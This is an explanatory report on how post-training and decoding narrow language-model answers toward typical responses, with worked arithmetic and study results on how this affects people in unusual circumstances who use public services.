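# Language models tuned toward typical answers, and people with minority needs in public services

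## What a typical answer is, and when it fails someone

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, from a very large body of earlier text, which words are likely to come next. Public bodies use these models to answer questions about rules and services, translate, summarise case records or responses to public consultations, and screen people such as applicants for benefits or jobs. Before release, developers tune a model to give answers that people rate highly, which tends to concentrate its output on typical responses. A typical response is good for most people, but it can be wrong or useless in an atypical case, where it does not fit the person's facts, language or culture. If many agencies rely on the same model, that person may get the same wrong answer from each of them.

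### How a model arrives at an answer

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a language model as a tree of possible texts. Each branch adds one token (a word or piece of a word) and has a probability. A complete answer is a path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its branches. In this picture, the model gives some probability to every text that could follow a question, including gibberish, rather than storing one answer. The most probable text is called the mode.

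Decoding selects one sequence of tokens from the many a model could produce. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, takes the most likely token at every step. It can miss the most likely complete text (the mode), because a likely first word sometimes leads into unlikely sentences, but it generally produces something typical and gives much the same text on every run. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

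The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, shows how a base model and a tuned model each continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

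Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good answers to example questions, token by token. In preference tuning, they train it using judgments about which of two answers is better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these judgments to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the judgments directly, without a reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

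Mode-seeking means any tendency to put most of the probability on one or a few typical outputs. It can come from training or from decoding. An agency can switch from greedy decoding to sampling in a minute, but sampling will hardly ever produce an answer that training has left with almost no probability.

### A rule with two answers

Suppose the correct answer to a question about a benefit is A for 90% of the people who ask and B for the other 10%, depending on a fact that nobody thinks to mention. Many real rules work this way. Guardian's Allowance, a British payment to people bringing up someone else's child, normally requires both of the child's parents to be dead, but a carer can also qualify if one parent is alive and cannot be found. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models answer questions about British government services, points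 out that a single page of the official website gov.uk may contain several such conditions because it has to serve everyone who reads it.

If 1,000 people ask, and A is the right answer for the 900 in the majority and B for the 100 in the minority, a model that always answers A is right for 900 people and wrong for 100. A model that answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time is right, on average, for 810 of the majority and 10 of the minority, or 820 people in all (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A model that first asks for the fact that determines which answer applies can be right for everyone.

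| What the model does | Right for the majority | Right for the minority | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Samples A and B in proportion | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Asks for the deciding fact | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% |

The pattern holds for any majority share *p* above one half. Always giving the common answer is right with probability *p*. Sampling is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lower by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). So an agency that picks the system with the highest overall accuracy will pick the one that gives everyone in the minority the wrong answer. Sampling is also a poor remedy, because in the example it corrects the answer for ten people but gives a wrong answer to ninety who would otherwise have had the right one.

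Asking works only if the person knows the fact and understands the question, and the model then applies the rule correctly. The model can instead state both branches, "A if both parents are dead, B if one is alive and untraceable", and let the reader choose, as the official page does. This puts more work on the reader, which matters for someone who struggles with official prose, but it shows them both possibilities.

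Models do not reliably ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models released between 2023 and 2025 a set of 1,000 trivia-style questions, of which 575 were ambiguous (for example, who played Annie, without saying in which film version). When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly often, in many cases 60 to 80% of the time, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told simply to answer, they generally gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The models most inclined to ask did so on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Under the benefit rule, a model that asked 5% of the time and otherwise said A would be right for 5% of the minority, half as many as sampling would reach.

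The exact rate comes from old models answering trivia, so it may not apply to newer models or to casework, and other tests give different rates. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of legal benchmarks, cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on Chinese civil cases, models could give a verdict without asking for clarification, so the researchers had to instruct them to ask before the models' questions could be graded.

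Much newer systems have the same failing. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had four attorneys each read ten chatbot conversations on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The models tested were as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attorneys in all three fields found that the chatbots failed to collect facts needed for a sound analysis. After a car accident, for example, two of the models never asked about neurological injury, and one attorney remarked that laypeople tend to mention only what they think is most serious. Forty conversations are a small sample, and the attorneys had no transcripts from human advisers for comparison. Still, the finding is directly relevant to the 90/10 problem, because the person with the unusual fact often does not know that it matters.

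### Same treatment and assumed facts

Two carers in identical circumstances lose nothing by receiving the same answer word for word, so sameness is not in itself a fault. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight kinds according to the variety a user would want. A question with one correct answer calls for no variety, but repeated requests for a riddle should produce different riddles, not the same riddle reworded.

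The category of underspecified tasks with many correct answers could mislead an administrator. If the task is to name one Spanish-speaking country, Peru and Chile serve any asker equally well. A benefit question with a missing fact is also underspecified, but each asker has exactly one right answer. If the model varied its answers to that question, chance would determine whether people were told correctly what they are entitled to.

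Under Article 3 of the model code in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7* (2007), public authorities must treat people in the same situation in the same way, and must justify any difference objectively. Two claimants with the same facts would have a fair complaint if a model's random sampling gave them different answers. Under the code, authorities may also use their powers only where "the established facts and the applicable law" entitle them to, and a detail that a model has filled in because it is common is not an established fact.

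Greece refused to appoint a Jehovah's Witness as an accountant because its rules excluded anyone convicted of a serious crime, and he had been convicted for refusing to wear a military uniform. The European Court of Human Rights held, according to PastPaperHero's study summary *Thlimmenos v. Greece, 31 Eur. Ct. H.R. 15 (2001)*, that a state can also discriminate by failing, without good reason, to treat people differently when their situations differ significantly. People made that screening decision by applying a blanket rule, and a model that scored him like any other convict would repeat it. In Britain, a passage of the Equality Act 2010 reproduced by the Legal Action Group sets a related duty. Public authorities must have due regard to the need to take steps to meet the different needs of people who share a protected characteristic. This covers needs linked to religion or disability,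 but not needs that arise only from having an untraceable co-parent, which is not a protected characteristic.

The harm to look for is an answer based on typical facts that do not apply to the person. The Open Data Institute, a British research body that led the CitizenQuery work, published a clear example. A small charity asked about its tax deadline, and the model Qwen3-32B gave the standard Self Assessment date without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. The same model wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. The grant is available in England, where most British claimants live.

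Some errors are of a different kind because they are wrong for everyone, whether or not their case is typical. Another model in the same tests stated that someone caring for a child whose parents have died can get Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who has died. A remedy aimed at unusual cases would not fix this error.

The assumed fact doesn't have to be true of most people, either. Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager and walking out counts as a resignation. The reply began "Assuming you're in California", where only about one American in nine lives. The researchers work at Berkeley and used a university interface, so the guess may have been based on some hint of location. The reply also stated the assumption, so a reader in Ohio could catch it. An unstated assumption is worse because it is harder to catch, and the person who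 trusts the answer bears the consequences. Which?, the British consumer organisation, warns that anyone who acts on a wrong reply from the government's chatbot still owes the tax and may face a penalty.

A typical answer can fail someone when the model misreads their language or customs. It may read a dialect word in its standard sense, or translate a kinship term as the nearest English one and lose the relationship on which a claim depends. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it, so the model has less material from which to learn that the majority reading is wrong. A summary can also leave out the one line in a file that made the case unusual, and the official who reads the summary has no reason to ask about it.

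### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject often infer that minorities are harmed from the fact that outputs are more alike. Rios-Sialer argues that generative models amplify the dominant patterns in their training data, which erases the patterns of minority populations and increases the associated harms. In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes love stories about a nurse, and without further prompting the nurse is a woman in a heterosexual relationship. This is evidence of what the model produces by default, but it cannot show that anyone got a worse service, because no one in the experiment was seeking one.

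There are three claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. To support the claim that outputs have become narrower, a researcher has to draw many answers from a base model and from its tuned descendant, under the same decoding settings, and compare how much each set varies. For public services, only differences in meaning matter much.

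Whether some groups get worse service is a separate question. Answering it requires correct answers worked out for each person's circumstances, and results broken down by group. The cleanest design uses pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. Overall scores are not enough. On the CitizenQuery test, which scores factual agreement with the official answer from 0 to 1, eleven models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 when given no worked examples, and every model's median was higher than its average. Most answers were good, with a tail of bad ones, but that tail would appear whether the failures clustered on people in unusual circumstances or fell at random.

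The claim that narrowing causes the worse service is the hardest to establish. Testing it requires making the same model more or less narrow, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether errors in atypical cases change. Alternatively, the model may never have learned answer B because little text about it exists, or it may have learned a rule that has since changed. Stating the deciding fact outright helps to separate these explanations. If the model then gives B, it had learned B and the fault lay in its default. If it still gives A, more variety in its answers is unlikely to help.

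A model can also be extremely narrow and still serve the minority well. If it were tuned to put nearly all its probability on asking "Are both of the child's parents dead?", it would help them more than any amount of sampling would.

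## How tuning concentrates a model on majority answers

Preference tuning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in a model's output. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model was equally likely to give either before tuning, then tuning with ordinary settings moves the model toward giving A about 98% of the time. This follows algebraically from the quantity that developers maximise in preference tuning.

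### From raters' votes to a model's output

The reward model in RLHF gives every answer y a score r(y). Most developers fit these scores to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater picks A over B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B), therefore equals the natural logarithm of the odds in A's favour. A 60/40 split gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, a 51/49 split gives 0.04, and a 90/10 split gives 2.2.

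Suppose developers then tuned the model only for the highest average score. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51/49 split would be enough to make the model stop giving answer B. The average is highest when the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

Developers usually add a restraint, mainly because a model tuned on scores alone drifts into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. They subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers drawn from the tuned model π, where π_ref is the reference model, typically the model as it stood before preference tuning. The full objective is

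average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

To find the best trade-off, imagine shifting a sliver of probability from B to A. For each unit shifted, the average score rises by r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises by β times the difference between ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] and ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]. At the optimum, written π*, the gain and the cost must be equal, since otherwise another small shift would improve the total. Rearranging gives

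ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

So the log-odds of two answers after tuning are their log-odds before tuning plus the reward gap divided by β. The same condition holds for every pair of answers, which gives the general form

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to one. DPO aims at the same optimum, so the arithmetic applies there too.

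When raters split 60/40 in favor of A, tuning multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows A's share of the output for three starting points.

| Share of A in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 93.5% |

In the bottom row, the reference model favoured B by four to one, while a modest majority of raters preferred A. At β = 1 the tuned model still gives B most of the time, but at β = 0.1 it gives A 93.5% of the time. The two answers are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the reference model's odds of B over A, here at β ≈ 0.29.

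The value of β means little apart from the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. How strongly tuning favours the better-scoring of two answers depends on the gap between their scores divided by β, which can be very large. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. If both answers start out equally likely, the better-scoring one ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice favours a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models on checkable tasks omit the KL term.

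Whether this counts as collapse depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer with a nonzero probability in the reference model keeps a nonzero probability in the tuned one. The proof is sound, but it is little help to a person who needs the rare answer, because a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still nonzero.

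The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation. Real training stops earlier and uses a limited model, so the table shows only the direction in which tuning pushes. How much diversity a given model loses has to be measured.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They compare tuned models with one that reproduces the raters' split. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, such a model would choose apples 70% of the time. KL-penalised tuning achieves this when β = 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, as in the first cell of the table, but no real language model spreads its probability that evenly.

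The bias is worst when the reference model strongly favors one answer. If it gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, and 60% of raters prefer B, the tuned model at β = 1 would still give A 98.5% of the time. A better reward model would not help, because the scores in this example already reflect the raters' views exactly. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with others of the same general family does not remove the bias. Stopping the training early reduces it but cannot remove it, because the target itself is biased.

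They tested how strongly reference models favor one response over another, using two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt in a public preference dataset, they generated two responses and compared their probabilities. The reference model's relative preference was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences over the same pairs were spread much more evenly. Length may explain part of this. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one just because it is shorter.

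This evidence is weaker than it looks for public services, where only differences in meaning matter much. A model can write "you qualify" in a great many ways, each with a tiny probability, and a claimant's chance of being told this is the sum of those probabilities. Two individual texts can differ a millionfold in probability even when the total probabilities of their meanings are fairly close. The formula carries over to meanings if all wordings of an answer have the same score, but the lopsided ratios in the experiment do not.

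Matching the raters' split is also the wrong goal for many official questions. Xiao and colleagues call for it only when a question has no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion or taste. Whether a carer qualifies for Guardian's Allowance has a correct answer, and a model that reproduced a 90/10 split on it would be using the proportional sampling that left 18% of askers with a wrong answer. Preference collapse is a more direct worry when, for example, an official asks a model what residents would want from a new library and the model gives the majority's wish every time.

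Explanations of this concentration differ. Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to the KL penalty, because it carries the reference model's biases into the tuned model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward and argues that the KL penalty opposes it. Both descriptions fit the formula, which has a term for the reference odds and a term for the reward gap. A higher β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model, while a lower β magnifies whatever lead the raters gave to one answer. If the reference model and the raters both favour the majority answer, no setting of β raises the minority answer's share above its starting level.

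### When two answers score the same

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a prompt has two correct answers, they earn the same reward, so the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Ideal tuning removes nearly all the wrong answers and leaves the two correct ones at about 90% and 10%. The rarer answer becomes more frequent, but the other is still nine times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β does not change this ratio.

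Real models do worse than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and gave both numbers the same reward if the format was right. Ideally, the trained model would still produce both numbers in their original proportions. Across a range of values of β and several random starts, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one number. In most of those runs, that number was 1, which the base model already favoured.

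Dymetman (2026) offers an explanation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of correct answers gets a perfect score, even one answer repeated every time, so the objective does not reward variety. With a small penalty, the optimum preserves the base model's proportions among correct answers, but an actual network may be unable to represent that optimum exactly. Training must then produce some imperfect distribution instead. Dymetman compares two such distributions in a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When the penalty is small enough, the second scores higher because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. This argument rests on a toy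 example, though it is consistent with what happened to the 1s and 2s.

When a person asks about a benefit, several answers may be equally correct but not equally useful. A council office and a specialist charity might both be right answers to "who can help me with this?" Right-or-wrong rewards don't train a model to mention the charity more often than it did before, and in practice the model may stop mentioning it.

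### Why reversing the penalty does not restore variety

Textbooks often explain narrowing by the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. In the usual account, given by Lambert, reverse KL penalises a model only where the model itself places probability, so it can settle on one peak of a target distribution and ignore the others. This is called mode-seeking. Forward KL penalises a model wherever the target has probability that the model lacks, which encourages it to cover every peak. Standard preference tuning uses reverse KL, so switching to forward KL is an obvious idea.

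GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not carry over to language models. It comes from problems in which the model is too simple for its target, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. The curve must either sit on one hump or stretch across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent many humps, and if it can match the target exactly, minimizing KL in either direction gives the same result.

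There is another difference. In tuning, the penalty measures distance from the reference model, and the reference model is not the target. The target is whatever distribution best balances reward against the penalty. Choosing reverse KL makes that target π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), suitably scaled. Choosing forward KL makes it

β · π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Either target can have one peak or several, depending on the rewards, the reference model and β.

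In the 60/40 example, switching to forward KL does little to reduce the concentration on the majority answer. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the forward-KL formula gives A about 89% of the output, compared with 98% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01 it gives A almost 99%. If two answers have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so the rarer answer stays as rare as before, as it does under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead, so that the target gives every good answer a high probability.

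### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, doubt the equal-rewards argument's assumption that raters give equal ratings to answers they find equally good. They cite psychological research in which people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies, they will show typicality bias, favouring typical text even when it is no better.

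Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that cancels out. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The reference probability now has an exponent greater than one, which widens existing differences, as lowering the temperature does in decoding. If the reference model gives two equally useful answers 80% and 20% of the time, the odds are four to one. Without typicality bias, the tuned model keeps the 80/20 split for any β. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, the odds become 16 to one, and the tuned model gives the common answer 94% of the time. If α is three times β, the exponent is 4, the odds become 256 to one,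 and the common answer's share rises to 99.6%.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating more often than expected by chance. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality between it and the other response went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

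This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the estimate can't be used in the formula directly, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the corresponding α for the whole answer is 0.57 divided by 100, or 0.0057. At β = 0.1 that gives an exponent of 1.057, which moves the 80/20 split only to 81/19. For two answers of five tokens each, the split would move to 95/5. Under the theory, then, sharpening should be strong for short answers or a very small β, and much weaker for long answers at moderate β.

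Other factors could also explain part of the effect. Two responses rated equally correct can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a rater can reasonably prefer the clearer one. Across four further datasets and five base models, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response was also the more probable one 54 to 62 percent of the time. But they could not hold correctness fixed in those datasets, so better answers may simply have been more probable. In one of the four, the judgments came from GPT-4 instead of people.

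The measurements do not establish that tuning has the same effect on answers for people in unusual situations. They concern text that a base model finds improbable, and an unusual fact can appear in ordinary prose. It is plausible that raters also distrust unfamiliar facts, or answers based on an exception they have never heard of, but the HelpSteer test does not separate unusual rules from unusual wording.

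### One reward for everyone

Training a reward model on pooled votes also discards information about who cast them. In one hypothetical population, every rater picks A 74% of the time. In another, 80% of raters belong to a group that picks A 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that picks A 10% of the time. The pooled share is again 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Both populations produce the same reward gap of about 1.05, and at β = 0.1, starting from equal odds, both produce a model that gives B about once in 35,000 answers. In the second population, that model almost never gives a fifth of the people the answer they pick 90% of the time.

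Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They show that fitting a single reward model amounts to averaging the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. From this they derive a minimum distance between the shared reward and the reward that would suit a given group. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

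They then define an alignment gap, which is how much better a group would do, by its own standards, with a model tuned for it alone than with the shared model. Their impossibility theorem gives a lower limit for this gap, which likewise rises with the group's distinctiveness and falls with its size. If a group is distinctive at all, the gap cannot be zero. Distinctiveness affects the limit more than size does. Size enters the formula as one minus the group's share of the data, which is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.99 for one that makes up 1%, so shrinking a group from half the data can at most double the limit.

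"Impossibility" is a strong word for this, because separate reward models could avoid the part of the gap that comes from pooling votes. The rest arises because everyone who types the same prompt gets the same distribution of answers, and no way of counting votes can make one distribution ideal for groups that want opposite things. Chakraborty and colleagues accept this and aim for a single model that does as well as possible for the worst-off group.

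Their experiments suggest that pooling votes does harm even when the groups' wishes are compatible. They used artificial votes to tune GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue film reviews. Four-fifths of the votes favoured positive reviews regardless of length, and the other fifth favoured short reviews regardless of tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but the model tuned on the pooled votes wrote positive reviews without keeping them short.

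In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices. The researchers also report an overall figure that weights the groups equally. The last column instead weights them by their share of the data, as a test on a random sample of users would.

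| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority | Overall, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model is wrong about the minority more often than a coin toss would be, yet its overall accuracy is slightly higher than with equal groups. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this problem. Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority has already appeared at two to one, which fits the limited role of group size in the theorem.

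The errors carried through to the tuned model. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from tuned models with answers from the original model, Tulu2-7B. With a ten-to-one majority, the tuned model won only about 45% of comparisons in each of three datasets when judged by the minority's preferences, so tuning left the minority slightly worse off. It won between 54% and 56% when judged by the majority's preferences. These percentages are rough because the study used only 50 prompts and simulated raters, but the direction was the same in all three datasets.

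Pooling and amplification are separate faults. Optimisation could magnify a small lead even if the reward model represented each group's views perfectly, which is the case Xiao and colleagues analyse. If optimisation instead reproduced the pooled split exactly, as it would at β = 1 with an even reference model, the minority in the two-group example would still get its preferred answer only 26% of the time.

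### When concentration harms an atypical person

Every probability and reward in these derivations is for a particular prompt, so the theory only covers competing answers to the same prompt. This limits what it predicts about public services, because people in unusual circumstances often word their prompts differently, or could.

One example is the carer looking after a nephew whose mother is dead and whose father cannot be found. If the carer mentions only the mother's death, the prompt is the same as many other people's, and most of them know where the father is. Raters therefore have good reason to prefer the usual answer, and tuning will make the model give it nearly every time. The more strongly the model concentrates on that answer, the less likely the carer is to get the right one by luck.

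If the carer does mention that nobody can trace the father, the exception becomes the correct answer for everyone who writes that prompt, and concentration can work in the carer's favour. Suppose the reference model applies the exception half the time and the general rule the other half. If 60% of raters recognise the exception as correct, tuning at β = 0.1 pushes the model toward applying it 98% of the time. If only 40% do, because the exception looks like a mistake to people who know the general rule, the same tuning pushes the model toward applying it less than 2% of the time. So once the person has stated the fact, tuning does harm where raters undervalue the right answer. These raters may not know the rule, may find the answer unfamiliar, or may outnumber the people who know better.

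A model can also fail the carer because the exception appeared too rarely in the text it was trained on before preference tuning. If the reference model applies the exception only 1% of the time, and 60% of raters recognise it as correct, tuning at β = 0.1 raises the 1% to about 37%. Most carers would still get the wrong answer, but tuning would have improved their chances.

The same arithmetic applies to a reply that asks a question. Suppose a prompt leaves out the father, and raters choose between asking "Is the other parent alive, and do you know where they are?" and giving the confident answer. Tuning at β = 0.1 can make the model ask almost every time if 60% of raters prefer the question, and almost never if 60% find it tiresome and prefer an answer. In the second situation, the 40% who wanted the question may include everyone whose case depends on it.

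## Measuring how far a model's answers have narrowed

The finished chat models in one open family, Olmo 3, keep little more than a third of the variety in meaning that their shared base model had. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by drawing sixteen answers to each of several thousand prompts at every stage of training. The figure is easy to misread because some of the missing variety was wrong answers, and some may have moved into longer answers that each cover several views.

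### Drawing and sorting the samples

To compare a tuned model with its base, a researcher starts with prompts that have several good answers and samples the same number of answers from each model. A small sample shows a model's common answers well but often misses rare ones. In sixteen samples, an answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of appearing at least once, and an answer that it gives 1% of the time has a 15% chance.

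Measuring narrowing also requires a comparison with people's answers. Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from digressions and contradictions, so a tuned model's answers can be much less varied than its base model's and still be at least as varied as those of a group of people answering the same question.

The last step is to mark each answer as good or bad and measure the variety again among the good ones. If the tuned model's good answers vary as much as the base model's good answers, tuning has only removed errors. This works only for tasks where someone can check the answers.

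### Two scores for variety

Both of the usual scores rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that defines a direction in a space of many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt.

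The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, one writes the similarities in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to one and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

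Suppose someone asks a model four times who can help with a benefit claim, and it names the council three times and a charity once. If we treat the two replies as wholly unrelated, three of the six pairs have distance 1 and three have distance 0, so the mean distance is 0.5. The nonzero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75. In practice, different replies to one question share a topic and a style, so a similarity of 0.7 between them is more realistic.

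| Four answers | Distance, unrelated replies | Vendi score, unrelated replies | Distance, similarity 0.7 | Vendi score, similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three the same, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
| Two of each | 0.67 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.53 |
| All different | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 2.18 |

A Vendi score is useful for comparing models under the same embedding. It is not a count of ideas, since the four different ideas in the bottom row score about two.

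Both scores are also insensitive to rare answers. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time, at a distance of 0.3 from its usual answer, adds only about 0.006 to the mean distance. If the model stopped giving that answer, its score would hardly change, even though someone in an unusual situation may need that answer.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 15 tasks included summaries, computer code, mathematics, stories and contested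 questions, most with 500 prompts each. For Think models, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's mean pairwise distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
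| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers. In the Think line, it removed most of the variety, and preference tuning then removed very little. Think's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two similar models, and a model that learns to imitate them takes on their limited range. Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources. It lost less variety than Think in supervised fine-tuning on 13 of the 15 tasks, and then lost much more in preference tuning. Both lines used DPO, so the stage at which they lost variety depended on the data and on how much variety the earlier stage had left.

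The two training histories differ in more than the number of teachers, though. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think checkpoint, so its −38 is the loss that remained after a partial recovery. Nobody has yet retrained the same model with two teachers and then with ten. The two lines also ended at nearly the same level, which suggests that broader data may delay the loss more than prevent it.

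RL-Zero's 93% contrasts with the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made a model produce only the number 1 or only the number 2. The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they stayed close to the base model, which most agencies would find unusable. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, about as many as the base model's 56%, while Think solved 93%.

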